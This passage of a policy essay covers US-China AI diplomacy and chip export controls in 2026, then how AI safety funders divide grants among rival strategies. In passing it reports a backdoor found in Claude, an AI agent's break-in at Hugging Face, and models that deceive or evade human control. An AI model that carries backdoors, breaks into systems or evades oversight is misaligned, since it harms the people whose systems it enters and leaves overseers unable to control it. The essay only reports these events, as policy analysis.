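Chip controls stayed off the agenda too. According to Stan, the US trade representative said afterwards that nobody had raised them. The leaders created a Board of Trade for "non-sensitive goods", a phrase that the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* interprets as excluding advanced semiconductors, AI and export controls.

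Two weeks later, on 31 May, the Commerce Department closed a gap in the rules. The year before, the administration had announced it would not enforce a Biden-era regulation on worldwide chip sales, and some Chinese companies may have concluded that their subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia no longer needed licences. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that these subsidiaries did need licences, wherever they were located. Officials presented this as a clarification of a 2023 rule, but it tightened controls in practice for any Chinese firm that had relied on the gap.

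### Accusations of distillation and the Washington summit

Relations over AI worsened during the summer. The Chinese company Moonshot released a model, Kimi K3, that came close to the best American ones, and people in Washington argued about whether Chinese firms had built such models by distillation. Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and China's commerce ministry accused the United States of double standards and "AI hegemonism". *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) adds that a Chinese government database reported a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, after which Alibaba banned its staff from using it. The Next Web reported that on 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

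Twelve days after the accusation, Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI at a meeting in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gives AI one sentence at the end of a report on trade negotiations, and AI was roughly as minor a topic in the meeting itself. The Americans proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first US-China AI dialogue, presumably meaning the first of the new series.

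Xi then spent three days in Washington. On the morning of the 24th, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and said that AI's development should always be under human control. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests that week.

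He did not get them, but the two governments did announce their most concrete step so far. According to *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, they would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua listed this seventh of the eight. The White House announced the same arrangement in nearly the same words, except that it called the technology "super intelligence" and said both leaders had agreed to use that term. Xinhua called it AI throughout.

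*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House did not define an incident. The most valuable reports would be embarrassing ones, such as a report of a lab losing control of a model, and without an agreed definition a government can leave them out. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

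### The November rule and the Shenzhen meeting

On 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia, the Commerce Department restricted China's use of American chips in other countries. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, which was legal as long as the chips did not go to China. The new rule, which took effect immediately, requires overseas data centres that serve companies from China and certain other countries to identify their end users. It also adds licensing requirements for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

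The timing looks like a deliberate show of strength, and The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that Trump often takes or threatens such action before he meets Xi. The same report also offers a domestic explanation. Commerce was under pressure over claims that it had ignored smuggling, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese businesswoman. She used to run Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The department might have issued the rule that week even if Trump had not been about to meet Xi.

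Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later anyway. Trump told NBC afterwards that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they had not gone into what "minimum" meant. The same day, he said in a speech that he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports both remarks.

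Bessent was more specific the next day. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no AI should launch a major military operation by itself. This would extend the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons to conventional ones. But neither government has explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). People outside a military also can't easily tell whether an officer weighed a decision or approved an AI's choice within seconds.

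Bessent insisted that the understanding had nothing to do with competition over AI, and in the same interview he praised the new limits on remote access to chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the two leaders are expected to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What the Chinese side says it wants

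Chinese officials have consistently said that they want to work with the United States on AI governance and that they want it to stop restricting Chinese technology companies. They objected to the restrictions in Geneva in 2024 and were still objecting in Washington in 2026.

Mark Beall, an American advocate, met Communist Party advisers, lab directors and security strategists. He writes in Townhall (2026) that each conversation began with complaints about export controls, then limits on remote computing, then blacklists. Only then did his hosts ask to shift from competition to "managed risk". Beall concludes that American pressure is working. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, suspects that the Chinese have learned that safety is the subject Americans most want to discuss and use it to bring up chips. Beall's conversations would also fit that explanation.

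Beijing's complaints alone are weak evidence that chip controls endanger a treaty, because any government preparing to negotiate has reason to exaggerate its objections. China's customs blockade of the H200 is better evidence of what Beijing wants, because it deprives Chinese companies of computing power they badly need. A government that mainly wanted more American chips would have let the H200 in. Perhaps Beijing wants newer chips and hopes to get them by refusing the older ones, or perhaps it cares more about building its own chip industry than about next year's AI models.

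American statements need the same caution. When Bessent says that China is "probably many years behind" in chips, he is defending his government's policy. Trump claimed that China shared his wish to leave AI alone, but Xi contradicted him a few hours later.

Chinese scholars have more freedom to criticise both sides, though not unlimited freedom. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, faults China for never having published an agenda or objectives for the dialogue, which leaves Americans to set the terms. Xiao's main request to Washington is a modest one, to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a round of talks. This would suit Beijing, but Xiao is also predicting that such timing does damage. The American agencies published their accusations five days after Xiao's essay appeared, and the Commerce Department issued its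 rule three days before Shenzhen. Both meetings went ahead, though they may have achieved less than they would have otherwise.

Beijing's reaction to the AI companies' proposals may matter more for a treaty than its complaints about chips. Stan reports that Beijing dismissed the industry's call for a slowdown as fearmongering. Chinese officials had an obvious reason to distrust the call, because Amodei had promised in his essay that a coordinated slowdown would preserve the American lead.

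Other countries have taken up China's argument. In July, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries and no major Western democracy. When Amodei and Sam Altman asked the UN Security Council for shared rules in September, Pakistan, a founding member of China's organization, warned that steps taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". The controls that the US adopted to stay ahead of China had made Pakistan suspicious of a safety proposal, and a worldwide treaty would need Pakistan's cooperation too.

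### Whether to trade chips for safety

Sebastian Mallaby's proposal to relax the controls in return for a safety pact is attractive in one respect, because it offers China something it asked for both in Geneva in 2024 and in Washington in 2026. The US government has also already relaxed controls in return for other things. It postponed the affiliates rule as part of a trade deal, and it allowed H200 sales while taking a 25% tariff on them. A supporter of Mallaby could reasonably ask why it should refuse to do the same for safety.

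Singer thinks the United States should reject any such deal, as it did in 2024, and considers a grand bargain neither realistic nor desirable. He wants a narrow conversation about extreme risks, starting with how to test models for them, which he thinks is possible now because China takes those risks more seriously. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic's Jack Clark said its results were similar to his company's. China's interest in safety therefore grew while American controls were in force, though it might have grown faster without them.

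His Carnegie colleague Matt Sheehan explains why bargaining for cooperation on safety might not work. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he argues that making AI safe is a complex problem that keeps changing, and that a government won't solve it by making half-hearted concessions to a rival. If Chinese officials only want to talk about chips, he says, the Americans should walk away.

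The strength of this objection depends on the commitment. A promise to test models thoroughly is worth little from someone who made it only to get chips, since an inspector can't easily distinguish a serious test from a token one. A limit on the size of a training run depends less on sincerity if inspectors can check it. Countries have often signed arms control treaties for selfish reasons, and inspectors could still count their missiles. Trading chips for computing limits that inspectors could check would therefore be better than trading them for promises that rely on good intentions.

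It would still be hard to arrange, because Washington can't take back chips that have arrived in China, while Beijing can abandon a commitment at any time. The United States could release chips in instalments as China met its obligations. But it would probably have to offer chips better than the H200, and those would shrink the lead that made some Americans willing to negotiate. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, argues that controls are losing their value because smuggling is widespread and labs get more out of each chip, so the United States should stop relying on chips alone. If controls are losing their value, anyone who does want to trade them should do it soon.

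Sheehan's alternative is "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own systems safer, whatever the other did, because it considered this essential to its own security. The two would meet to exchange methods and learn what the other was doing. Americans could explain how they test for models that can design new germs or evade human control, and China could explain how it registers and tests models before release. Some of this knowledge could also help build dangerous systems, so Sheehan would share only methods that add far more safety than capability. His example is a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. The meetings would not require trust. Sheehan thinks dialogue often shows whether the other side has thought seriously about a danger, though that does not guarantee that it will act.

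The dialogue that the two governments announced in September looks much like Sheehan's approach, and it suits people who want both chip controls and diplomacy. If nobody is bargaining over chips, a new chip rule does less damage to the talks. But the governments haven't kept the subjects as far apart as Sheehan would like. Bessent and He Lifeng discussed AI during trade talks, and Bessent also comments publicly on chip policy. Sheehan admits that his approach might not be enough. It treats binding agreements as a bonus, so if avoiding catastrophe requires both countries to slow down, better testing on each side won't suffice.

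### Counting chips

A treaty that limited computing power would need someone to count the chips. This is feasible now because a few companies design nearly all of the best chips and a few factories make them, so sales leave records.

Export controls add to those records. A Chinese company that buys H200s must vet its customers and make sure that no banned organisation uses the chips remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If ten buyers had taken their full quotas, the American government would have had paperwork on up to 750,000 chips inside China. The November rule calls for overseas data centres to name their users, which is close to the information a treaty inspector would want. Congress is also considering bills that would require companies to verify that chips remain where they are supposed to be.

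But controls also give people a reason to hide chips, and smuggled chips don't appear in records. The Megaspeed case suggests how slowly officials catch up. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected sites with Singapore's police the next month. The rule meant to close that kind of route came out in November 2026. Inspectors trying to catch a secret training run could not wait that long, since a run might take a few months.

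The larger worry is that controls push China to make its own chips, which no American company would sell or count. Bessent says Chinese firms have ordered few H200s because they are trying to build their own supply chain, and the customs blockade supports his explanation. It is less clear that the controls caused this effort, since China's leaders adopted the Made in China 2025 plan, with its targets for domestic technology, seven years before the first AI chip controls. The controls probably added urgency by showing that Washington could cut off the supply, and relaxing them in January did not make China dependent again. Offering Nvidia's best chips would better test whether relaxing controls can do that, because the H200 was already an older model.

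Anthropic and Bessent say China's chip supply is small for now, though both have an interest in believing the controls work. Even a small supply could matter, because a secret project needs only enough chips for one training run, and a run needs fewer chips as methods improve.

Inspectors could count Chinese-made chips if Beijing agreed, because chip factories are large and few. But America would lose the ability to count them without permission. Only America has had that ability, since Beijing can't learn from American sales records how many chips American labs are using. A treaty that bound both countries would need inspections in both, and China is more likely to accept them if America does too. The loss would therefore matter most early in a deal, when Washington would want to check Chinese promises before inspectors had been let in.

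### How much the controls affected the talks

| Date | Chip controls and accusations | Talks on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Oct.–Nov. 2023 | US tightens controls | Biden and Xi agree to start a dialogue |
| May 2024 | Controls remain | Geneva meeting, no meaningful progress |
| Late 2024 | US tightens controls in December | Leaders agree that humans decide on nuclear weapons |
| Oct.–Nov. 2025 | US postpones affiliates rule | China raises AI; no follow-up |
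| January 2026 | US allows H200 sales | None announced |
| May 2026 | US closes subsidiary gap on 31 May | Leaders agree in Beijing to launch a dialogue |
| September 2026 | US accuses six firms of distillation | Regular dialogue and incident channel |
| November 2026 | US restricts overseas data centres | "Minimum guardrails", undefined; humans in military decisions |

Tighter controls have not reliably wrecked talks. In the autumn of 2026, the incident channel followed the accusations by less than three weeks, and the Shenzhen meeting followed the data-centre rule by three days. The record also doesn't support the view that loosening controls helps. China gave no visible safety commitment in return for the H200 sales, and the Beijing summit four months later produced only a promise to talk.

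These few events can't settle the question. Trump and Xi also wanted to preserve a trade truce and reopen the Strait of Hormuz, so they would probably have met whatever the Commerce Department did about chips. AI was also becoming more alarming, with Mythos in April and the OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face in July, and fear could have kept the talks going despite the controls. Above all, there is no comparison case, because every official US-China conversation about AI has taken place with chip controls in force, and no other rival is close enough to the frontier for America to have tried diplomacy without them.

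Another possibility is that the talks survived because they required so little of either side. A government can set up a hotline with a country that is restricting its industry, but it might not let that country's inspectors into its data centres. If so, the damage from chip controls would appear only when the two sides tried to negotiate real limits, which they have not done.

In 2026, American opposition to international limits on AI seems to have been at least as large an obstacle to a treaty as the chip controls. Trump and Kratsios both publicly rejected such limits, and Washington had asked the G20 not to govern AI. China can't sign a treaty restraining AI in both countries while an American president refuses to let anyone restrain it, no matter how many chips China can buy.

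The evidence that diplomacy weakens the controls is more direct. The US suspended the affiliates rule as part of the 2025 trade deal. Asked in November about the delay in restricting sales to Megaspeed, Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) had interpreted Xi's conduct at the Beijing summit as partly an effort to prevent new export controls. The trade truce expires in January 2027, and until then each new chip rule will put at risk a deal that Trump wants to keep.

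## How funders divide grants among rival strategies

Philanthropic funders make trade-offs between AI safety strategies each time they approve a grant, much as the US government did on a larger scale when it gave up some of its chip controls for calmer relations with China. A handful of these funders pay for most independent work on AI safety. No single funder decides how the whole field's money is divided, but the largest, Coefficient Giving, comes closest. Coefficient, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. An adviser to another fund estimated after its 2024 grant round that Good Ventures supplied more than half of all charitable money for AI safety.

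### Worldview diversification

Coefficient's best-known method for dividing money is worldview diversification. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky defined a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. In one of his examples, Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns against cages bought the equivalent of a year of a hen's life for about a cent, while a leading malaria charity prevented the loss of a year of human life for about $100. Someone who values the two equally should consider the cage campaigns 10,000 times better, but someone who thinks chickens don't suffer in a way that matters should give the campaigns nothing.

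More research on costs won't settle that disagreement. A funder could back its best guess, and Karnofsky took that option seriously, since a charity has less reason than an investor to fear a total loss. He rejected it because he found several worldviews highly plausible and thought returns would diminish quickly. He roughly guessed that giving ten times as much money to a cause such as farm animal welfare would accomplish only twice as much.

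Suppose a funder has ten equal sums to divide among ten worldviews. One sum achieves 5 units of good under the best worldview and 1 unit under each of the others. If ten sums achieve only twice as much good as one, putting them all into the best worldview achieves 5 × 2 = 10 units, while giving one to each worldview achieves 5 + 9 = 14.

Karnofsky also gave an ethical argument. If people with different values had to agree on a rule before learning which of them would be rich, they might agree that the rich one should put some money into everyone's causes. His third argument was that a funder with staff in several fields can change direction quickly when its views change.

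His worldviews correspond to whole causes: helping the global poor, reducing the suffering of farm animals, and preventing global catastrophes. All four AI strategies fall within the last of these, so the method gives no way to divide money among them. The arithmetic also adds the ten results together, which is reasonable when one grant doesn't reduce the benefit of another, as with malaria nets and hen welfare. If the ten recipients undermined one another's work, spreading the money would still be better only if the conflicts destroyed less than 4 of the 14 units, or about 29%.

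The ethical argument is also less relevant to AI strategies. Most campaigners for a halt and most safety researchers at labs share the goal of avoiding a catastrophe. They disagree mainly about facts, such as how hard alignment is, so they can gain more by comparing evidence than by agreeing to split the money. But the argument for keeping options open applies to AI strategies just as well as to causes.

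### From $168 million to over $1 billion

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Karnofsky thought in 2016 that tens of millions of dollars a year could probably fund the best opportunities in a cause like this one. The field can absorb far more now, but his argument from diminishing returns is also stronger at a billion dollars than it was then.

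Coefficient Giving spreads its AI money across strategies without assigning each a share. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger writes that Coefficient has no single theory of how to make AI go well and supports work that seems good across many possible futures. Historically, it has tried to make the last dollar do about the same amount of good in each area. Berger likes this approach partly because it is "relatively strategy-agnostic", meaning that Coefficient should fund any proposal that clears the bar for cost-effectiveness, whichever strategy it serves. He worries about funders who think they have all the answers and treat the groups they support almost as subcontractors.

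Coefficient does hedge explicitly about timing. Claire Zabel leads a team that plans for the possibility that AI will transform the world within a few years, while teams organised by theme spread their bets across shorter and longer timelines. Timing affects the choice of strategy, since a treaty that takes ten years to negotiate would come too late if superintelligence arrives in three. But a funder can hedge about timing and still back only one strategy. For example, it could put all its money into alignment by paying for one project that will finish in two years and another that will take eight.

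Coefficient has become quicker at approving grants. A typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator. Coefficient approved an initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. Tsimerman is setting up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Quick approval is valuable if time is short, and it saves staff time, which Coefficient says is the main limit on its work. But when two people can approve a grant, colleagues on other teams have fewer chances to object that it would undermine someone else's grantee.

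### The S-process

A smaller funder, the Estonian programmer and early Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn, lets people who disagree spend separately. He gives much of his money through the S-process, short for "simulation process". The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a round in which 12 recommenders judged the applications.

Each recommender states how valuable the first dollar to each group would be, and the total at which an extra dollar would be worth nothing. These two figures define a line showing how the value of an extra dollar falls as the total rises, and the recommender can bend the line into a curve. The recommenders then read one another's notes, discuss the applications and revise their figures. Tallinn similarly states how much he values money spent on each recommender's advice and how quickly that value falls.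 Software then simulates spending the budget a thousand dollars at a time. Each thousand goes to the recommender whose advice Tallinn values most at that point, and from there to the group that recommender values most. Tallinn can then adjust the results.

Suppose Tallinn has $1 million and trusts two recommenders equally, so each controls $500,000. Hana wants a halt, and Luis thinks careful labs are the best hope. Three groups apply: a campaign for a halt, a programme training researchers for labs, and an independent evaluator that tests models. Hana values the first dollar to the campaign at 10 and the first dollar to the training programme at 0. Luis does the reverse. Both value the first dollar to the evaluator at 6. The value of each further dollar to a group falls linearly, reaching zero when the group has received $1 million, and each recommender accounts for what the other has already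 given.

Hana funds the campaign until another dollar there is worth no more to her than a dollar given to the evaluator, and Luis does the same with the training programme. The campaign and the programme end up with about $454,500 each, and the evaluator gets $90,900. The second row of the table shows that the evaluator would get the most if one person spent the whole million using the average of Hana's and Luis's values.

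| Who decides | Halt campaign | Evaluator | Lab training programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hana and Luis each spend half | $454,500 | $90,900 | $454,500 |
| One budget, average of their values | $294,100 | $411,800 | $294,100 |
| One budget, average that also counts harm | $147,100 | $705,900 | $147,100 |

In the last row, each recommender thinks a dollar for the other's favourite does harm, valued at −5. Averaging their values then moves most of the money to the group they both like. When they spend separately, the objections don't change the allocation, because Hana wouldn't have funded the training programme anyway and can't stop Luis from funding it.

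According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), the organisers intended the system to generally favour grants that at least one recommender is excited to fund over grants that all of them are excited to fund. A recommender who considers a grant harmful can publicly disown it, and the fund then prints an asterisk beside the group's name. The fund also simulates an extra recommender with the average of everyone's values, but in 2025 this accounted for only $3.58 million of the $34.33 million recommended.

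The S-process is therefore good at protecting minority strategies but poor at preventing conflicts between strategies. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often rival strategies interfere with one another. If interference is rare, funders who divide grants as in the last row of the table waste money on a compromise that nobody thinks is best, but if it is common, funders who divide them as in the first row pay two groups to undo each other's work.

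### Tallinn's priorities and his recommenders' choices

Berger's bar is neutral between strategies, but Tallinn has published a list of what he wants. It includes certification of data centres, speed limits on AI development, liability laws, labelling requirements, committees with the power to veto dangerous projects, and off-switches. He also wants constructive work, such as AI for healthcare and safety controls built into hardware. The restrictive measures would suit people who want a halt or a treaty. A speed limit or an off-switch would constrain careful labs as well as careless ones.

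His recommenders don't have to follow the list, and their choices vary from year to year. They recommended only $54,000 for MIRI, which wants a worldwide halt, in the 2024 round, and $1.607 million in 2025. In 2025, 97% of the money recommended for MIRI came from the three recommenders on the "Freedom Track", a panel asked to consider how AI might concentrate authority. The fund had expected that panel to recommend between $2 million and $4 million in all, but it recommended $13.99 million. The main panel recommended only $46,000 for MIRI, but its six members included Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who run MIRI and may have stayed out of that decision.

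Tallinn had already paid MIRI $215,000, but the other $1.392 million was a matching pledge that he pays only as other people donate. In *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (2025), he called the fund's money "ridiculously contested" and wanted applicants to raise more elsewhere. Matching gives outside donors a say over which strategies grow, and it suits a group with many loyal supporters better than one whose work only specialists appreciate.

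The S-process can do only so much to balance the field because it distributes much less money than Coefficient. Its 2025 round was about a tenth as large as Coefficient's spending on AI that year. For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million, some of it for climate change and animal welfare, while Coefficient expected to distribute more than $1 billion. Even if Tallinn doubled his support for halt advocacy, its share of all grants might still shrink.

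### Regranting and donor advice

Manifund, an online platform for charitable projects, spreads decisions even more widely. It gives budgets to "regrantors", who mostly have other jobs and can fund any project they like. Manifund reports that 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025. It argues that many people will make better grants with their first $100,000 than a professional will with their last $100,000, because they know promising researchers whom a foundation has never met. Many of its best regrantors have been lab employees. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, for example, helped fund Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, in its first months.

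Regranting is subject to the unilateralist's curse, in which the person who most overestimates a project goes ahead with it. If 13 regrantors independently considered a harmful proposal and each had a 10% chance of mistaking it for a good one, at least one would fund it 75% of the time. If the proposal needed two people's approval, as at Coefficient, the same error rate would let it through 1% of the time. But if a proposal were excellent but odd, and each person had a 50% chance of seeing its merit, Coefficient's two people would both approve it a quarter of the time, while at least one of the 13 regrantors would almost certainly fund it. Since regrantors make small grants, from starting budgets of around $100,000, the extra mistakes are usually tolerable. But a small grant can still start something large, as Manifund hopes its grants will.

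Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors and directed more than $60 million in 2025. It also runs a pooled fund open to anyone, which received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors that year, according to Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. Longview doesn't list most of the grants it recommends, so outsiders can't tell how it balances the four strategies.

### Sorting the large grants

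The table sorts two sets of large grants by strategy. Coefficient named four big AI grants in its 2026 update. Eight groups received recommendations of at least $1 million each in Tallinn's 2025 round. The table omits one of them, SecureDNA, because it works on biosecurity. No funder labels its grants by strategy, so the table's labels are judgements.

| Recipient | Funder | Amount | Strategy it most directly helps | Reason for doubt |
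|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Coefficient | $160m | Inside-lab | A halt would also need alignment research |
| Redwood Research | Coefficient | Over $70m, two years | Inside-lab | A government institute also uses its methods |
| Epoch AI | Coefficient | $68m, three years | None in particular | Publishes data that all sides use |
| Tsimerman's institute | Coefficient | $10m at first | Inside-lab | Too new to judge |
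| AI Futures Project | Tallinn | $2.0m | Treaty | Published its treaty plan later |
| AI Policy Institute | Tallinn | $1.6m | None in particular | Polls on regulation can help several strategies |
| MIRI | Tallinn | $1.6m | Halt | Little |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | Tallinn | $1.3m | None in particular | Runs a forum where all sides argue |
| Palisade Research | Tallinn | $1.1m | None in particular | Demonstrates dangers to officials and the public |
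| RAND's technology and security centre | Tallinn | $1.0m | Democratic-lead | Better chip security could help a treaty |
| Principles of Intelligence | Tallinn | $1.0m | Inside-lab | Its researchers range widely |

On this count, about $240 million of Coefficient's $308 million went to the kind of technical research that frontier labs can use, and none went to halt advocacy. Tallinn's seven grants were spread much more evenly. His recommenders gave at least $1 million each to the halt, treaty and democratic-lead strategies, though these sums are far smaller than Coefficient's.

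Coefficient Giving chose which grants to mention, and a funder recruiting founders for new research groups will naturally mention research groups. The four grants it mentioned make up less than a third of what it expects to commit in 2026, and some of its policy grants may never be made public. Coefficient's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says that it has supported work at two think tanks, RAND and the Center for New American Security, on enforcement mechanisms built into chips. That work could help Washington enforce export controls or help inspectors verify a treaty.

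The most disputable choice is to count independent alignment research as help for the inside-lab strategy. Labs can use the results to build more powerful models with more confidence. But a halt is supposed to last until researchers have solved alignment, so campaigners for a halt need the research too. If those three Coefficient grants moved to "none in particular", the table would show no support from Coefficient for any one strategy. Nearly all of Tallinn's grants are for "general support", so a recipient can change strategy after the money arrives. The AI Futures Project was best known for a forecast when it got its grant, and published its plan for a US-China deal the following year.

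### How little goes to halt advocacy

Doubtful labels alone cannot explain the funding gap for halt advocacy. PauseAI US wants a treaty banning superintelligence until people know how to control it. It has more than 15 local groups, and its lobbying in Washington and in members' districts has led to over 100 meetings with policymakers. It is not on the 2024 or 2025 list of Tallinn's grants. But Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has named the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute among its funders, so it may have received money in another round or through one of the fund's early "speculation grants".

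Elmore accused Coefficient, then still Open Philanthropy, of being evasive with her because "they want Anthropic to win". Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president. These ties give some grounds for suspicion, but Elmore cited no document or remark that showed such a motive. A refusal could also reflect anything from strong opposition to a belief that the group fell just short of the standard for funding.

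Coefficient's other decisions partly test the suspicion that it wants to protect Anthropic from regulation. That motive would make it odd for Coefficient to support Americans for Responsible Innovation, but Good Ventures made a significant contribution to the group on Coefficient's recommendation. The group later attacked a federal bill for giving up too much state regulation. Coefficient also declined to fund the Center for AI Policy, which wanted strict licensing but did not campaign for a halt. General caution about lobbying explains this decision and the refusal to fund halt advocacy at least as well as loyalty to Anthropic does. A sincere belief that labs can be responsible would also explain both, and would have much the same effect on halt advocacy as the motive Elmore suspects.

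Good Ventures also declines some grants that Coefficient admires. Coefficient cites conservative groups that might do influential work on AI policy but may not suit Good Ventures. Other donors can fill such gaps, as Tallinn's recommenders did when they gave $777,000 to the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank, but the gaps are large. The adviser who estimated Good Ventures' share guessed that groups in the categories it avoids could reach only about a quarter of all philanthropic money, and that they had to clear a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in Tallinn's 2024 round. In 2025, Coefficient said the grants it recommended to outside donors were typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety.

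Halt advocacy does have some money, though. The Future of Life Institute, which organised both the pause letter and the superintelligence statement, could draw on a very large gift from Vitalik Buterin and has its own lobbying arm. The movement depends on a few donors outside the largest foundation, so it has less money than technical research but is free to criticise the companies in which other donors have invested.

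### The Center for AI Policy and the case against advocacy

The Center for AI Policy closed in 2025, after two years and more than 400 meetings with congressional staff. It had drafted a law that would have required licences and independent audits for advanced AI and given the government emergency powers. Tallinn's 2024 grant round had recommended $288,000 for the center. When its money ran short, no large funder covered the shortfall.

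Its executive director estimated that AI governance groups employed three researchers for every advocate. A former colleague thought five to one was more realistic, and guessed that about 2.5% of all spending on AI safety, or some $20 million a year, went to direct advocacy. Because funders don't publish everything, the share could have been anywhere from 1% to 15%. A much larger share of Tallinn's 2025 round, about 14%, went to MIRI, the AI Policy Institute, Encode, the Secure AI Project and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, all of which campaign or lobby.

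A ratio of three to one doesn't show that there are too few advocates, because nobody knows the ideal proportion and somebody has to work out what a licensing law should contain before anyone can lobby for it. The figures are also getting old. In February 2026 Anthropic gave Public First Action as much as the estimate for a year of direct advocacy, though the money was for election campaigns and didn't help groups that want the labs to stop.

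The closure is weak evidence of prejudice against advocacy, since the center had made mistakes. The former colleague says it hired too fast, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Two founding members left early over disagreements about its direction. Several people who knew the funding world blamed the closure on these problems more than on any general opposition to lobbying. But none of them called the center harmful, as a funder worried about backfire would need to believe it was.

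Funders have two main reasons to set a high bar for advocacy grants. Advocacy can backfire by making AI safety a partisan cause or locking in a bad law, whereas a failed research project usually just wastes money. Advocates may also use up congressional staffers' limited attention. The center's executive director thought an average staffer had only 20 or 30 minutes a year to think about AI, and a clumsy group might take up that time when a better one needed it.

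The first worry is serious, because Congress seldom repeals laws. But a bill can include an expiry date, and AI would have become a political issue even without lobbying from safety groups. In 2026, pressure from advocates helped improve Trahan's bill, but Leicht thinks it also scared off other sponsors.

Meetings sometimes help one another, whereas the second worry assumes that they compete. For example, Representative Bill Foster spoke at the center's demonstration of AI dangers and later attended other groups' events on the subject, though he might have gone anyway.

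American tax law also affects how funders divide their grants. Donations to groups that mainly lobby are not tax-deductible, and many foundations and donor-advised funds can't support such groups at all. Foundations also may not pay for political campaigns. Some of the money that goes to research would therefore not have been available for lobbying, even if the funders had favored it.

Research also carries risks that funders miss if they treat it as harmless when comparing it with advocacy. A technique that makes a powerful model easier to control also makes it easier to sell, and campaigners complain that respected safety researchers help companies look responsible. A funder that asks whether a campaign might damage the labs' work should also ask whether its research grants weaken the case for a halt.

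### Checking one grant against another

The S-process has no way to record how a grant to one group changes the value of a grant to another. Recommenders draw a separate curve for each group, and the software adds the values up. In that calculation, giving the halt campaign another $100,000 never changes the value of the next dollar to the lab training programme. A recommender who noticed a conflict could lower a curve by hand after talking to the others, but would have to guess how much money the rival group would get.

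Recording every interaction would be impractical. The 2025 round supported 89 organisations, which make 3,916 pairs, and in most pairs the two organisations' work is unrelated. A funder could learn most of what matters by looking only at the 45 pairs among its ten largest grants.

A cost-effectiveness bar can miss the same problem. Suppose a funder approves any $10 million grant that raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at least 0.4 percentage points. A proposal that would add 0.5 points passes. But if it would also lower that chance by 0.2 points by making another grantee's work less likely to succeed, its net gain is 0.3 points and the funder should reject it. The investigator will notice this only if they think to ask about the other grantee. Coefficient's account of its faster approvals describes sign-offs, deadlines and grant sizes but includes no step for checking whether a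 grant would hinder other grantees, though its grantmakers may well discuss such conflicts informally.

Funders already consider some of these effects. Coefficient tells prospective donors that right-of-centre groups benefit from identifiably right-of-centre funders, because the source of a policy group's money affects its standing and influence. The fear that weak advocates will crowd out strong ones is also about how one group can hinder another. Funders seem to raise such concerns mostly about advocacy, which suggests that they apply a test to halt campaigns that they don't apply to research groups.

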